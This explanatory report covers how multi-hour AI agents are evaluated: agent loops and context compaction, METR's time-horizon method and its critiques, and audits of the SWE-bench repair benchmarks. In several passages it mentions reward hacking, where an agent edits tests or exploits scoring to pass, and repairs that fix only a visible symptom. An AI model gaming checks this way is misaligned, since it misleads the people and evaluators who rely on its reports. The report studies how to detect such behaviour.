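# Multi-hour AI agents for software debugging and research tasks: what has been shown and how reliability is assessed

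## What a multi-hour agent does and what counts as success

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a command line or a web search, reading the results, and choosing its next step until it stops. Engineers use agents to trace and repair software failures, and AI developers use them for parts of their own research. The length of tasks that agents can complete has grown quickly. In AXRP's September 2025 interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said the best models succeeded roughly half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. His rough figure for mid-2023 was fifteen minutes. METR has since had to add much longer tasks to its tests.

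How reliable agents are on multi-hour tasks depends a good deal on what "long" and "success" mean. People use both words in several ways, and readers can easily mistake a result about one meaning for a result about another.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, known as the scaffold or harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and its permissions, and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold executes it, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and control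 returns to the user. One complete attempt at a task is a run, and its step-by-step record is the run log. A run can contain hundreds of tool calls, and its main product is often the code that the agent changed.

Because the scaffold re-sends the history at every step, the total amount of text the model receives grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the history is half a million tokens long after 500 steps, but the model has received about 125 million in total. Providers avoid most of the extra computation by caching the part of the prompt that has not changed.

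The other limit is the context window, the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can handle in one call. Long runs overflow it, and caching does not help. Performance also declines well before the window is full. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, every model recalls information less accurately as its context grows, though some decline more gradually than others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributes this partly to the architecture, in which n tokens have n² pairwise relationships, and partly to training data in which long sequences are rare.

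The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes the history when the window is nearly full and the agent continues in a fresh window with only the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, discards old tool output, and reloads the five files it used most recently. Deciding what to keep is the hard part, because a detail may turn out to matter only hours later. Asan (2026), in *Agents That Run for Hours Without Forgetting, or Going Broke*, calls the summary the most dangerous operation in the system. Asan is an engineer at Edge Delta, which sells an agent for investigating software failures. That agent is prompted to write down its key findings when the window is half full. The scaffold compacts at 65%, with instructions to preserve exact identifiers, error messages and failed approaches. When a summary goes wrong, Asan writes,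 the run still finishes, but "it just quietly forgot the one ID that mattered." This is one vendor's account and gives no failure rates, but any scaffold that summarizes can lose a detail the agent later needs.

Long runs therefore need a memory outside the context window. The agent often keeps a text file of what it has done and what remains, and rereads it after each reset. In InfoQ (2026), the practitioner Artem Bredikhin says that "every new context window is amnesia" and recommends written specifications, enforced tests and saving progress one code change at a time. Outside records also help an agent recover from crashes. A server may well restart during a run of several hours, so Edge Delta's scaffold logs each completed action and reuses the saved result after a restart. Without that, a resumed agent might submit the same code change twice.

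The main agent can also save space in its context window by handing a narrow job to a sub-agent that starts with an empty one. The sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. The gains can be modest. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, sub-agents improved one model's results on a web-browsing benchmark by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool with a defined input and output, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers.

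A test result therefore reflects the model and scaffold together. It can also become outdated quickly, because scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) points out that those assumptions go stale as models improve.

The agent's run ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not it has done the job, which makes the results harder to judge. Asan describes models that announce a log search in plain prose without issuing the call, so a simple scaffold treats the run as finished and cuts it off mid-investigation. Newer models can still stop early. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists ending a turn before the work is done among the behaviors that developers may need to handle.

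### A debugging investigation

Suppose an online shop's checkout service fails on a small share of orders, nearly always in the evening. An engineer gives an agent the source code, a week of logs and a test copy of the service, and asks it to find the cause and fix it.

The agent first tries to reproduce the failure. The logs show that the failed orders timed out while waiting for a database connection. The service keeps a pool of 20 connections, which orders borrow and return. The agent writes a script that places 5,000 ordinary orders, and all of them succeed. It then replays a recorded day of real traffic at ten times normal speed, and the errors appear after about an hour and a half.

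The agent's first hypothesis is that the database is slow, but query times during the failures look normal, so it rules that out. Its second is that the latest release is to blame, since that release went out the day the errors began and cut the time an order may wait for a connection from 30 seconds to 5. The agent restores the old setting and replays the day. The errors fall by more than half but do not vanish, which means the release made an existing fault visible. Its third hypothesis is that connections are going missing. The agent adds a counter, replays the day again, and finds 17 connections that orders borrowed and never returned. All 17 orders combined a discount code with a declined card. In the code for that case, the function exits before the line that returns the connection.

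This is the root cause, the fault that set off the failure, rather than one of its symptoms. It also explains why the problem appears in the evening. The service restarts every night with a full pool of connections, loses them through the day, and by evening has so few left that a burst of orders has to queue.

The agent moves the code that returns the connection so that it runs on every exit. It writes a test that declines 50 discounted orders and checks that the pool still holds 20 connections. It then runs the existing tests, replays the day a fourth time without errors, and writes up what it found.

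This is a long task because each step depends on the ones before. If a summary drops the result about the waiting time, the agent may well go back to that setting, see the errors fall, and conclude that the problem is solved. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives "iteratively debugging a complex system" as an example of a typical multi-hour task, where each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Real investigations can run much longer than this one. Edge Delta, for example, raised its agent's limit from 10 steps to 500, and to 1,000 for long-running work.

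### Why a research task is harder to score

Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether removing near-duplicate documents from the training data makes a small language model better at arithmetic. The agent writes a filter, trains five models on the filtered data and five on the original, and tests all ten. The filtered group averages 61.8% and the unfiltered group 60.6%, but scores within each group vary by about three points. The agent concludes that the experiment is too noisy to show an effect.

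A less careful agent might have trained one model of each kind, seen a gain of two points, and reported that filtering helps. Its code would run without errors and its report would read just as well, so someone has to examine the work to tell the two apart. They need to ask whether five models per group was enough, whether the models trained on the smaller, filtered data set saw each remaining document more often, whether the agent settled on arithmetic only after looking at several other scores, and whether the question was worth the computing time. Two competent reviewers could disagree on that last point, whereas in the checkout example a program can count the failed orders.

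Evaluators can get around this by choosing research tasks with results that can be scored numerically. Rein describes one in which the solver has to repair a neural network that someone has partly scrambled, which takes machine learning engineers about eight hours to do decently well. The score is based on the quality of the repaired network. But in a task like this, the solver is given both the problem and the measure of improvement, and Rein notes that in real work much of the challenge is figuring out what to do. One of Rein's colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because they all come with instructions and an automatic scoring rule.

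METR has since tried tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes one that asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The test was small and specialized, and its result rests on the opinion of one organization's staff, though there is no obvious alternative for a task of this kind.

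### Three meanings of "multi-hour"

"Multi-hour" can refer to how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR's time horizon uses human time in this way. It is the length of task, measured in human time, at which an agent should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%, as estimated from its results on many tasks. The time horizon measures difficulty, and METR states explicitly that it is not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human time is that of a skilled newcomer, such as a recent hire or a freelancer. Someone who has never seen the checkout code might need two days to find the lost connections, while the engineer who wrote it might need an hour.

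The agent's clock time is a separate quantity. In the checkout example, four replays of a full day at ten times normal speed take nearly ten hours, but the agent spends almost all of that time waiting, and the model's own work might take forty minutes. Clock time can be even more misleading for agents that stay on permanently. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that they spend most of their time asleep and wake for short runs when an event arrives, so a month of running time is very little evidence of how difficult the work is.

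Then there is total computation, which one can count in tokens. Evaluators usually cap it with a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in a run. Rein mentioned a cap of about 8 million tokens for METR's tests. Once many agents work in parallel, computation and clock time can move in different directions. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, compares two efforts to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem:

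| | Clock time | Agents | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 11 days | dozens, with a researcher directing them | about 6 billion |
| Later repeat | 28.7 hours | 1,000, with no researcher directing them | about one-third as many |

The repeat looks like little more than a day's work, but it took more than three years of agent time if all 1,000 agents worked throughout. The figures also don't cleanly measure improvement, because the second team started with 47 lemmas that the first had already proved.

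### Four kinds of success

The lowest standard of success is passing a test. Most benchmarks use it because it is easy to check and the result is unambiguous. If the agent in the checkout example had only enlarged the connection pool from 20 to 200, the replayed day would have run without errors, and a benchmark that used the replay as its test would have recorded a success. An agent may also pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by editing the test. Researchers call this reward hacking, and METR uses both software and human reviewers to look for it before publishing a result.

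A stricter standard requires the agent to name the right cause. Enlarging the connection pool fails this standard because the connections are still leaking. To score a diagnosis, evaluators need to know the true cause in advance, and the surest way is to plant the fault themselves. An agent can also diagnose the fault correctly and then write a bad repair.

Another measure of success is whether an expert accepts the work. A reviewer looks at things that tests leave out, such as whether the change duplicates existing code or whether a colleague could maintain it. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. Reviewers make mistakes too, and a tired one might approve a bad change.

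The shop cares whether the problem stays fixed in use. With 200 connections and a restart every night, the service would run without errors for months. If the company then stopped the nightly restarts for an unrelated reason, the errors would return within two weeks. A test on the day of the repair would have caught this only if it simulated two weeks without a restart.

A single success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed, whichever standard is used. Evaluators who repeat runs report either pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all of them do. The required success rate depends on the job. METR (2026) warns that a 50% time horizon of a given number of hours does not mean every shorter task can be delegated, because work that is hard to check and has serious consequences if done wrong may need a success rate of 98% or more before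 automating it is worthwhile.

The available evidence covers some of these standards better than others. Benchmarks can show how often agents meet a fixed scoring rule on a fixed set of tasks, usually that a test passes or that the agent names the right cause. Studies of run logs can show where an investigation went wrong and whether a passing run reached its result by sound steps. A demonstration can show that an agent completed a task at least once, possibly with human help, but its publisher chose which attempt to present. Deployment records can show what people hand over to agents, how often they step in, and whether a repair still works months later, if someone keeps track.

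## Timed tasks with automatic scoring

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the length of tasks that agents can handle. METR gives the same tasks to people and agents, times the people, scores the agents automatically, and estimates how quickly the agents' success rate falls as the tasks take people longer.

### From human times to a success curve

For most of 2026 METR used a set of 228 tasks. Sixty-six are very short software tasks, 157 come from a collection called HCAST that covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. Each task has written instructions and a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

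METR times the tasks by hiring professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. It gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task typically gets about four human attempts. METR discards the failures, because people often fail for reasons that have little to do with the task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 8 hours and a fourth gives up after 6, the human time is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2.5 hours. The ordinary average of the three times would be 3.7 hours, and including the person who gave up would raise it further. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

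METR first tries a new model on a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. It then starts six independent runs on each task in the main set, though one of its research notes gives eight as the typical number. Each run either passes or fails. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may have involved reward hacking, staff look for more by hand, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. METR also checks that the token budget did not cut the agent short. The whole process takes at least a week or two per model.

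METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so going from 1 hour to 2 counts as the same step as going from 8 to 16. With t for the human time of a task, the predicted chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

For each model, the fit estimates the 50% time horizon h, which is the task length t at which the chance of success is one half, and the slope β, which sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. It gives related tasks less weight, so a family of 16 near-variants counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

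An agent with a 50% chance of success at its time horizon may succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. When GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. The time a task takes a human therefore leaves out much of what determines whether an agent will succeed. Much of the uncertainty is about which tasks an agent can do, and running it again on a task it cannot do will often waste money.

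### Reading higher success rates off the curve

Once METR has h and β, it can calculate the horizon at any success rate by rearranging the formula:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In early 2026, METR estimated horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 close to 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour at 80%. With those round figures, the 80% horizon gives the slope β. When p is 0.8, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, and the formula becomes 1 = 12 × (1/4)^(1/β). So 4^(1/β) = 12, and β is ln 4 / ln 12, or about 0.558. For a 99% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, so the horizon is 12 hours × (1/99)^(1/0.558), or about 11 seconds.

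| Success rate | Horizon on the same curve |
|---|---|
| 20% | 144 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 14 minutes |
| 95% | just under 4 minutes |
| 99% | 11 seconds |

The rows at either end are extrapolations. METR had no 144-hour tasks, and the 11-second figure depends heavily on a slope that a few unusual results can change.

METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices shows how failures on very easy tasks can affect a model's estimated time horizons. Models occasionally fail such tasks, but the logistic curve treats these failures as nearly impossible, so a few of them make the whole fitted curve shallower. METR tried replacing Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. Although this could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. Using 9 and 2 hours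 in the formula gives a 99% horizon of nearly 4 minutes, about 20 times the figure for the real results, even though results on tasks longer than 15 minutes did not change.

METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates but declines to publish one at 99%. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human time. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would still fail only about three of the 300. The share of tasks with errors would have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

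METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends look much alike. This is plausible, but the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and are not independent measurements. METR also points out that doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time will have to test it on their own kind of task.

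### The November 2026 figures

By early 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the agents' limits. In January METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. The interval is so wide mostly because the set had too few tasks the model couldn't do. In May METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

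METR's update of November 20, 2026 added much harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours (more than three full working days) for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on the coding and optimization tasks, but they are weaker on the update's tasks that call for judgment.

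These figures replace several older ones that people still quote. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) put the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around 50 minutes and the doubling time at about seven months. David Rein's figure of two hours dates from September 2025. In January 2026 METR estimated 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and within weeks it estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The older estimates were reasonable when METR made them, but they don't describe current models.

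It is harder to say whether progress has sped up since January. METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date, and the result depends on the start date chosen. METR reported 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much shorter than the figure for the trend since 2019 but falls between the figures for the two later periods. Comparing only the end points, an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, gives a doubling time of a little over four months, though the two horizons come from different tasks.

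The human times for the longest tasks are also less certain than the others. According to Newsroom America, METR estimates that the added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, and METR's difficulty figures draw on estimates as well as timed attempts. This is largely because timing people on long tasks is expensive. One attempt at a 27-hour task takes most of a working week, METR wants several successful attempts per task, and some people will fail. In the January set, too, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

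Estimates can serve as rough substitutes for measured human times. METR compared the two on tasks that had both, and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true human time. A single person's timed attempt is only a little better, with 80% falling within a factor of three. Averaging several people's timed attempts reduces the error, but collecting more estimates from the same person does not correct a tendency to guess too high on long tasks. METR acknowledges that an error of this kind could have led it to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

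### How far the numbers can move

The choice of tasks has the largest effect on measured horizons. When METR moved to the 228-task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and one version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models had not changed. METR also changed the software that runs its tests, but that made less difference. On the old tasks, the new software lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9 minutes to 6 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, both changes well within the confidence intervals. Since the horizons of older models mostly fell and those of newer ones mostly rose, the trend since 2023 became steeper, and the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for selecting them, so a different, equally sensible selection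 would have given somewhat different horizons.

A few tasks can greatly change a strong model's measured time horizon. METR has published about 15% of its task set, and when it excluded those public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks, including one on which Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Training on the public tasks could produce such a gain, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. METR attributes the difference to Opus 4.6 being unusually good at optimization problems, which make up most of RE-Bench.

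The same note tries out other changes to the analysis:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| A different curve | up to 35% lower |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

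Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon, and many raise the 80% horizon. One of them corrects for errors in human times. Suppose a task would take a typical professional 10 hours, but the one person who tried it was slow and took 25. METR counts it among its longest tasks, and an agent that solves it gets credit for 25 hours of work. Tasks with the opposite error are placed lower on the scale, so overestimates are concentrated among the longest tasks. METR can't remove the errors, but it can add more, see how much the horizon rises, and extrapolate backwards to estimate the horizon without any errors. The resulting correction is so uncertain that METR could not rule out either zero or 60%.

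Even the lowest figure in the table is just inside the published confidence interval. METR also found an outright mistake in the fitting procedure, a term that made the curves too shallow. Correcting it in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tests how errors in the human times affect the trend. METR treats each human time as exact, even if it comes from a single attempt or an estimate. Carrying the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, the opposite direction from METR's own correction. If the people METR timed were systematically too fast or too slow by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour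 horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because an error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every horizon by the same factor. If METR's times were all 2.3 times too short, a model at 1 hour would be at 2.3 hours and one at 16 hours would be at about 37, but there would still be four doublings between them. The trend would change only if the error grew or shrank with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests one way this could happen, which is that METR assigned its stronger people to its harder tasks, but could not test it without data that METR has not released. If METR did that, the long tasks are longer than they look, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports.

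Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, questioned a different assumption in METR's formula, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models using item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Their main model relates a task's difficulty to its human time with a flexible curve shared by all the AI models, and adjusts for task families and for individual tasks that are unusually hard or easy.

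The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person ten times as long is barely harder for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models on some task families and tested the predictions on others. Their models outperformed the METR-style baseline on all 12 measures.

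Most of that improvement comes from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the old and new curves almost coincide, so the reanalysis hardly changes the multi-hour figures. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled result matched METR's chart almost perfectly. But the best models crossed the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in horizons in those years may have been easier to achieve than the same growth would be now.

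The relationship between task length and difficulty also affects forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should remain a straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty rises slowly with length somewhere above that point, horizons could shoot up with little real progress, and if it rises steeply, they could stall while models keep improving. METR's newest tasks extend into that range. Extrapolation is risky even without this problem. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's January data and found that they fit the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, whereas the alternative curves METR tried at most doubled them.

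The multi-hour horizons are accurate only to within a factor of two or three, so small gaps between models mean very little. METR says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The evidence for rapid growth is much stronger. Horizons have grown from minutes to more than a day of human work since 2023, and no known statistical error is large enough to account for that.

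### Clean tasks and missing context

A more basic objection is that even perfect statistics would only describe how agents do on METR's tasks, which differ from most real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. The engineer with the failing checkout service has to decide what counts as fixed, may have to ask a colleague why someone shortened the waiting time, and could break something else while making the repair. An agent that does well on METR's tasks might do much worse on work like this.

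The people METR times also lack context, so they take longer and the agent gets too much credit. In the checkout example, an agent that finds the lost connections gets credit for the two days a newcomer would need, but it saves the company only one hour of the original engineer's time.

METR accepts much of this. It says its human times probably overstate how long an expert would take in their normal job, but it considers the comparison fair because the agents lack context too. It also agrees that its tasks are "much 'cleaner'" than most economically valuable work. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that agents did worse on the messier ones. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate eight-hour stretches of people's jobs.

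METR defends the trend. It applied the same method to other fields and found similar exponential growth, although the horizons varied enormously. METR reports that horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at perceiving what was on the screen. The argument is that if many kinds of work show the same growth, the cleanness of one task set cannot fully explain it.

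Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, 2026), rejects this. Witkin replied in Transformer that the other benchmarks are unrealistic in much the same way, that many of their human times are guesses by the people who labeled the tasks, and that AI developers train their models heavily on all of them. Benchmarks with the same flaws can agree with each other and still mismeasure performance on real work.

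The point about training seems the strongest of these. Developers can train a model on an automatically scored task by letting it attempt the task many times and reinforcing whatever passes. METR concedes that developers do this extensively, and that it would have to build more realistic tasks than theirs to avoid overestimating real-world performance. A fixed gap between clean and messy work would not change the doubling time. But if developers keep training on tasks that can be scored automatically in particular, the gap could grow, and horizons on clean tasks would then rise faster than the ability to do ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from developers' internal success rates that this is already happening.

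Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty outside METR's own tasks. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance software jobs, although the price should roughly reflect the hours involved. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon means little where longer tasks are not reliably harder. Longer tasks are generally harder among METR's software tasks, which is a good reason to use the measure for self-contained software work and to be careful with it elsewhere.

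Very long horizons are also hard to interpret because most projects that take people months involve other people, who answer questions, change the requirements and review drafts. METR asks whether an agent with a three-year horizon could carry out a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager or with none. It says the question has no right answer because none of its tasks required going back and forth with a person.

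## Tests on software failures with a known cause

Some benchmarks directly test whether an agent can find and repair a fault in unfamiliar software, a skill for which METR's time horizons provide little evidence. These benchmarks use failures whose repair or root cause the evaluators already know. In repair benchmarks, the agent receives a code repository and a bug report, and hidden tests check its fix. In diagnosis benchmarks, it receives logs and measurements from a failing system and must identify what went wrong. Researchers have studied the repair benchmarks much more closely, and several audits in 2026 found that their scores can be too high or too low.

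### How repair benchmarks work

The best-known repair benchmark, SWE-bench, uses failures that programmers have already fixed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the design. Each task starts from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The benchmark pairs the report with the code change that resolved it and the tests that came with that change. The agent gets the text of the report and the code from before the fix. It can read files, run commands and edit the code, but it cannot see the fix or the tests.

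When the agent stops, the evaluators run two sets of tests on the edited code. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the developer's fix, so a failure there means the agent has broken something else. The repair counts only if every test passes. An agent therefore gets no credit for finding the right function if its fix gets one case wrong, but a working change counts in full even if the agent found it by chance and didn't understand the fault.

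SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI dropped the ones with vague reports or unfair tests. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, most of the 500 tasks would take an engineer less than an hour, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence about multi-hour work. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* has larger tasks, with fixes that average 107.4 lines of code across 4.1 files.

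Scores on SWE-bench Pro have risen quickly. When Scale AI introduced it in 2025, the best model, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of the tasks. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* page, which collects published scores, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9%. Both scores are averages over five runs by Anthropic. Small gaps between companies' models are weak evidence that one is better, because developers use different scaffolds and sometimes different rules. Alibaba's Qwen team corrected faulty tasks before testing its models, and another developer counts reward hacking as failure.

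### Tests that reject correct repairs

Tests that a developer wrote for one fix may fail a different fix that works just as well. OpenAI looked for this problem in 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the developer's code that the agent had no way of knowing. For example, the tests for one task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report. An agent can repair the fault but still fail if it gives its function a different name, because the import fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the bug report didn't ask for. In one task from the mathematics library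 SymPy, the developer's fix resolved three separate problems, and the tests check all three even though the bug report describes only one.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies and benchmarks, points out that these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed. But at least 82 tasks (59.4% of the 138), or about 16% of the full 500, are flawed. If no agent could solve those tasks legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining failures may have been caused by flaws in the benchmark.

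OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. A separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is unusable.

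The latest scores are hard to reconcile with that estimate. The engineers chose weak tests, which make a task easier to pass, as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. Excluding those tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark has tests or instructions that should make a correct repair fail. Scoring much above 75% should therefore be very difficult, but Fable 5.2 scored 93%. Perhaps many of the flaws are less serious than the reviewers thought, because a strong model can work out the missing detail from the surrounding code. Alternatively, models may have learned the details in training.

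There is good evidence that models saw material from SWE-bench Verified in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task's report doesn't specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework the task comes from, had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce parts of the original report or the developer's fix. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. In SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But OpenAI reported this in February, so it doesn't cover the models that now score around 90%.

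The surest way to prevent memorization is to write new problems. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks that people wrote for real repositories, with their own tests and no published solutions. The solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-5.5 scored highest at 70%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 58%. Both models are now several months old. Most DeepSWE tasks involve adding features, so they test diagnosis less than the SWE-bench tasks do.

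### Tests that accept wrong repairs

Hidden tests can also be too lenient. Django's database tools pass the user's password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The developer's fix for one SWE-bench task converts the password to text first. Twenty-five repairs by agents left out this step and still passed, because the test used only a password that was already text. They would fail with a password given as a number. This is a real fault, but a minor one because few people use such passwords.

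*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthens a benchmark's tests to find wrong repairs that pass the original ones. A language model first writes tests for code that the fix affects but the original tests never run. It then writes deliberately wrong repairs that pass all the tests so far, and adds tests to catch them. Another step loosens any new test that rejects a correct alternative repair. Of 11,041 repairs by the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests on SWE-bench Verified, 2,184 (about one in five) failed the stronger tests. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

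Some of the faults that tests miss are more serious. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django task in which a repair changes how one function escapes special characters. A second function, which turns web addresses into links, needs a matching change, but the tests check only the first function's output, so a repair that leaves out the second change still passes. Such a repair fixes only the visible symptom, much as enlarging the connection pool would in the checkout example.

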